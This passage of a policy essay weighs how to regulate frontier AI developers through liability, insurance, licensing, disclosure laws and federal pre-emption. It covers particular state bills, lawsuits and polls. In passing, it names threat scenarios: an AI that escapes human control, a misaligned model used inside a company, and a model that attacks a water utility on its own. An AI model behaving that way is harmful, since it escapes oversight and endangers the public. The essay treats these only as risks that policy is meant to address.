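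The gap could be much wider for AI. Trout and colleagues describe a worst case in which a catastrophe does about $100 billion of direct damage but costs the economy several trillion dollars, partly because insurers suddenly withdraw cover and businesses stop using the technology. If the total were $3 trillion, a company that expected to pay for all the direct damage would bear only about 3% of the loss, so it would still have far too little reason to prevent the disaster.

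Trout and colleagues discuss several ways to raise more money. One is a catastrophe bond, which pays investors well above the market rate for accepting that they could lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The money sits in a trust from the start, so it is available even if the company goes bankrupt. But these bonds make up only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market, and investors know far less about the risks of frontier AI than the companies do.

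After the worst outcomes, such as an AI system that escapes human control and cannot be stopped, there may be no working courts or insurers left. Only measures taken beforehand can help, so near misses and developers' internal precautions matter a great deal.

### What a capability limit could still do after diffusion

Strict liability and insurance, with a duty to report incidents, could largely deal with testing accidents while developers can pay damages and are within the courts' jurisdiction. They also help with hidden product defects. They do much less about a misaligned model inside a company, a terrorist with a downloaded model, or a disaster too costly for anyone to cover. A capability limit could address all of these risks in advance, though it would become less effective as capabilities spread.

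Licensing would remain effective longest against dangerous internal use of the newest models, because training them still takes computing clusters that governments can find. For example, a licence could forbid a company from letting a model work unsupervised on its successor until inspectors had checked the company's monitoring. Such a rule would not need to restrict the use of older models.

A limit loses much more of its value if a particular level of ability is dangerous no matter who reaches it. Suppose five companies can train a model capable of causing a catastrophe, and each has a 2% chance of causing one in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 10% a year. If licensing cuts each company's chance to 0.5%, the combined chance falls to about 2.5%. By Ball's estimate of falling costs, training such a model would cost a hundredth as much two years later. If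 50 unlicensed developers then trained equally dangerous models, each with the original 2% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe among them would be about 64% a year.

These numbers are invented, and the last one is probably too pessimistic, because people would have had two years to build defences and learn how to control such models. But that preparation would be most of what the licence had achieved. Extending the licence to all 50 developers would preserve more of the benefit, but it would require the ever wider controls that Kapoor and Narayanan warn about.

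Halting frontier AI development would face the same problem from abroad. Mills reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has praised a proposal by the company's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. If only the American companies stopped, Chinese laboratories could match today's public models within months, though they would need longer to match the unreleased ones.

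After that, they would have no stronger American model to distil from and would have to pay for each advance themselves. The frontier would probably move more slowly than it does now, but it would not stop. A longer halt would need China's agreement and a way to check large computing clusters in both countries. As training got cheaper, inspectors would have to watch smaller clusters in more countries.

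## Which demands can be won and kept?

Capability limits and rules on harm help only if a government adopts and keeps them. American states have considered both since 2024, but they have had more success with laws that require the largest developers to disclose what they are doing about safety.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's SB 1047 contained nearly every demand. It would have required developers to have safety plans, take reasonable care, and be able to shut their models down completely. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to identify their customers. If a violation caused harm, the attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations.

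The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up funder Y Combinator and several trade groups objected loudly that the liability provisions would stifle small companies. They also warned that developers could go to jail if customers misused their products, a claim that Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* describes as misleading. Governor Gavin Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill picked out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. This argument for use-based rules helped to defeat the liability bill.

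State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, followed it in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that it limits penalties to $1 million even when an incident kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The limit applies only to the state's penalties, so victims can still sue for negligence.

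Dropping liability did not stop companies from lobbying against SB 53 with new complaints, Transformer reported. Legislators added compulsory outside audits in July 2025 but removed them before the final vote, according to CSIS.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York followed a similar path. The first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required audits, which the industry opposed, and the legislature removed them before passing the bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, bring the law close to California's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

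New York's version is stricter in some ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines start at $1 million and can reach $3 million for later violations. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules without another legislative vote.

The law's most useful provision covers models that companies keep for internal use, which lawsuits and use-based rules hardly affect. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, the largest developers must give the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But companies write these assessments themselves, and the law relies on the usual threshold of 10^26 operations.

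### The Illinois liability shield

In February 2026 an Illinois senator introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). The bill would have shielded a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. In return, the developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until release, and publish a transparency report on the model.

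A critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model also had to have either helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or done something on its own that would be a crime if a person did it. The ARCH Act would impose strict liability at almost the same threshold.

The shield would, strangely, have removed the threat of damages once an accident became catastrophic. Suppose a large developer carelessly released a model that broke into a water utility on its own. The victims could have sued for negligence if 90 people became seriously ill, but not if 600 did.

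The bill's conditions for protection were also easy to meet. A developer could leave trade secrets out of its published protocol. It did not have to publish anything for a new model if it reasonably expected that the model would not differ materially from one it had already evaluated. A developer that ignored its protocol would have lost its protection, but the bill set no fine for doing so.

OpenAI supported the bill. A spokesperson said its approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Weil told Munis that the bill was "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said it would be very hard to prove that a company had caused such harm intentionally.

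OpenAI backed away from the liability shield within weeks. Miller (2026), in *It's just a bill*, reprints a report that OpenAI disowned the shield in written testimony to the Illinois Senate in May. OpenAI said it had backed the bill for other reasons and had merely been silent on liability, which is hard to accept because the shield was the bill's main provision.

SB 3444 went to a Senate subcommittee in February and had received no vote by the end of March, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). Legislators instead passed SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. An early version would have made developers liable when their models seriously harmed a child. SB 315 resembles the California and New York laws but also requires outside audits to check that companies follow their own safety frameworks. The Illinois House approved it unanimously, according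 to Capitol News Illinois, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

A demand that had failed in two states became law in a third about a year later. Disclosure laws also have support on the right. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes this fast. Another reason these laws succeed, according to CSIS, is that they mostly require what the leading companies already do.

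### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation but dropped it. President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws through a December 2025 executive order, which directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted.

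Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of this is a statute. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law. Many states have kept regulating, according to Levy's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). But Colorado retreated, replacing its law before any court had ruled on the suits from xAI and the Justice Department.

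Bills in Congress would treat the two kinds of demand differently. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that, for three years, would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but left alone laws on their use, according to the ArcaMax copy of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

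The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced in July, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still apply general law, regulate deployers and users, and protect children. Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would also override state rules on how developers manage catastrophic risk but keep judge-made common law, according to Mondaq's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*.

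Under these drafts, negligence suits and use-based rules would survive, but state rules on developers would not. Whether strict liability survived would depend on whether judges or a state legislature created it. If judges imposed it by deciding that frontier training was abnormally dangerous, they would be applying general law, which the bills protect. A state statute like the ARCH Act singles out AI developers, so the June draft might well have overridden it. It would have a better chance under the FRONTIER Act, because liability is not among the three areas that act would preempt.

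The FRONTIER Act was still in a House committee when LegiScan last recorded its status (*US HB9925*), and the pre-emption clause may change. In November Trahan proposed a federal "floor" that would let stronger state laws stand. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith 2026) says Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. But *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that President Trump could veto a bill that went too far. A strong federal law therefore looks unlikely before 2029 unless Trump agrees to it.

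### Are limits on developers politically dead?

The state record suggests that they are. No later bill in the four states that CSIS checked contains SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

In June 2026 an administration that had opposed most AI regulation imposed a harsher limit than any state had considered. On 12 June it used export controls to bar non-citizens from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic withdrew both until 1 July. According to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026), the government lifted the controls after the company added safeguards. An executive order the same month had set up only a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare nevertheless called the result a de facto licensing system in October. Developers that watched the government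 take a rival's models off the market have a strong reason to join the voluntary scheme.

Limits are therefore possible when a particular model frightens officials. But the June controls gave safety campaigners little of what they want. For 19 days they restricted who could use two models, but they did not stop Anthropic from training more powerful ones or require anyone to check whether the models were misaligned. A writer for the Institute for Law & AI criticised the government for improvising with powers not designed for AI and for giving the company no due process.

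The FRONTIER Act would give such limits a firmer legal basis. It would let a cabinet secretary restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Each violation could cost up to $10 million a day, so defying an order for 19 days could cost up to $190 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The Act would also forbid federal officials to restrict a frontier model on those grounds in any other way.

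On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal reported that the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models and cite company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. The suit relies on California's unfair competition law, which covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice.

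That law suits their aim because it lets a court order a company to stop a practice. Private plaintiffs cannot win damages under it, and they must show that they lost money or property. In 2023 California's Supreme Court ruled that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to respond to the practice, which should help the nonprofits.

A harder obstacle is a 1999 ruling by the same court that plaintiffs cannot use the law to attack conduct the legislature has permitted. The companies will probably argue that SB 53 regulates frontier development so that it can continue. The plaintiffs can answer that regulating an activity does not mean approving everything about it. If the companies win this argument, SB 53, a disclosure law, will have made a limit harder to get. Even if the plaintiffs win, the order will bind only the five companies.

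### What the polls measure

The AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reports majority support for both kinds of demand: 73% of American voters think AI companies should be liable for harm from technology they create, and 67% think the power of AI models should be restricted. The institute campaigns for stronger regulation. The liability result is also weak evidence of support for strict liability, since someone who thinks only careless companies should pay could give the same answer.

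The institute also polled Californians on SB 1047. *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* reported that 65% supported the bill as written and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 57% supported it. Newsom later vetoed the bill despite this support.

Some poll questions come close to proposing a licence. In September 2025, the Bullfinch Group surveyed 2,000 adults, including 1,700 registered voters, in a poll published by Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group. According to Demand Progress' *Instead of Listening to Americans*, 79% of voters said AI companies should "be required to prove their systems are safe" before releasing them to the public.

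But the question listed just before it in Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) was whether people might soon use AI to develop biological or nuclear weapons or blackmail users. If the interviews followed that order, respondents had just been thinking about the worst cases. A smaller share, 57%, supported more government oversight even if it slowed AI progress.

In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of adults wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. This survey is more persuasive because the Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to promote American technological strength, has less reason to want regulation. Public Citizen, which is now suing to stop frontier development, cites the result in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026). But support for "rules" could mean support for anything from SB 53 to a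 ban.

State laws are popular too. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports a survey of 1,022 voters by the children's advocacy group. It found that 59% opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, including Republicans by 50% to 31%. GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) describes a Massachusetts poll that found general support for nine proposed rules, including fines of up to $1 million per violation.

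Voters seem to care less about AI than these numbers imply. Smith observes that it was rarely a headline issue in the 2026 midterm campaign, and politicians can safely ignore a large majority's views on AI if those people vote on other issues.

### What each demand offers campaigners

Liability is the easiest demand to explain, because most people already think that whoever causes harm should pay for it. It has support in both parties. The AI LEAD Act, from Durbin, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, would also require foreign developers to name someone in the United States to receive lawsuits, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). Parents who have lost children make powerful witnesses. But companies strongly resist new liability, and after SB 1047 failed, the leading state bills of 2025 all left it out, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted.

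Some in the AI industry support use-based rules, at least in principle. Writing for Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that states should police harmful uses of AI and leave the national market to Congress. That would leave room for sector rules and fraud laws. But when Colorado passed a broad law on AI use, xAI sued. Campaigners offered such support should ask the company which specific bill it would back.

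Capability limits can win support from national security officials, who can act within days. But those officials mostly want to keep powerful models from foreigners, and may accept an American company using a misaligned one internally. Campaigners also have to explain compute thresholds and why they want to restrict a product before it has hurt anybody.

Campaigning for liability carries its own risk, because victims already have rights that a legislature can take away. A failed campaign for licensing leaves the law as it was, but a campaign for liability can prompt companies to seek legal protection, as gun makers successfully did after cities sued them. SB 3444 offered AI developers immunity for mass deaths in return for disclosures that went little beyond what SB 53 now requires in California. Ball's plan would similarly offer protection from liability in return for outside inspection.

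An open grant of immunity seems hard to defend, since OpenAI disowned the idea within weeks. A less visible version, such as a clause in a long federal bill, might meet less opposition. Campaigners for disclosure laws can guard against this by insisting on a sentence that preserves victims' right to sue. A company that has just said it does not want immunity would find that sentence awkward to oppose.
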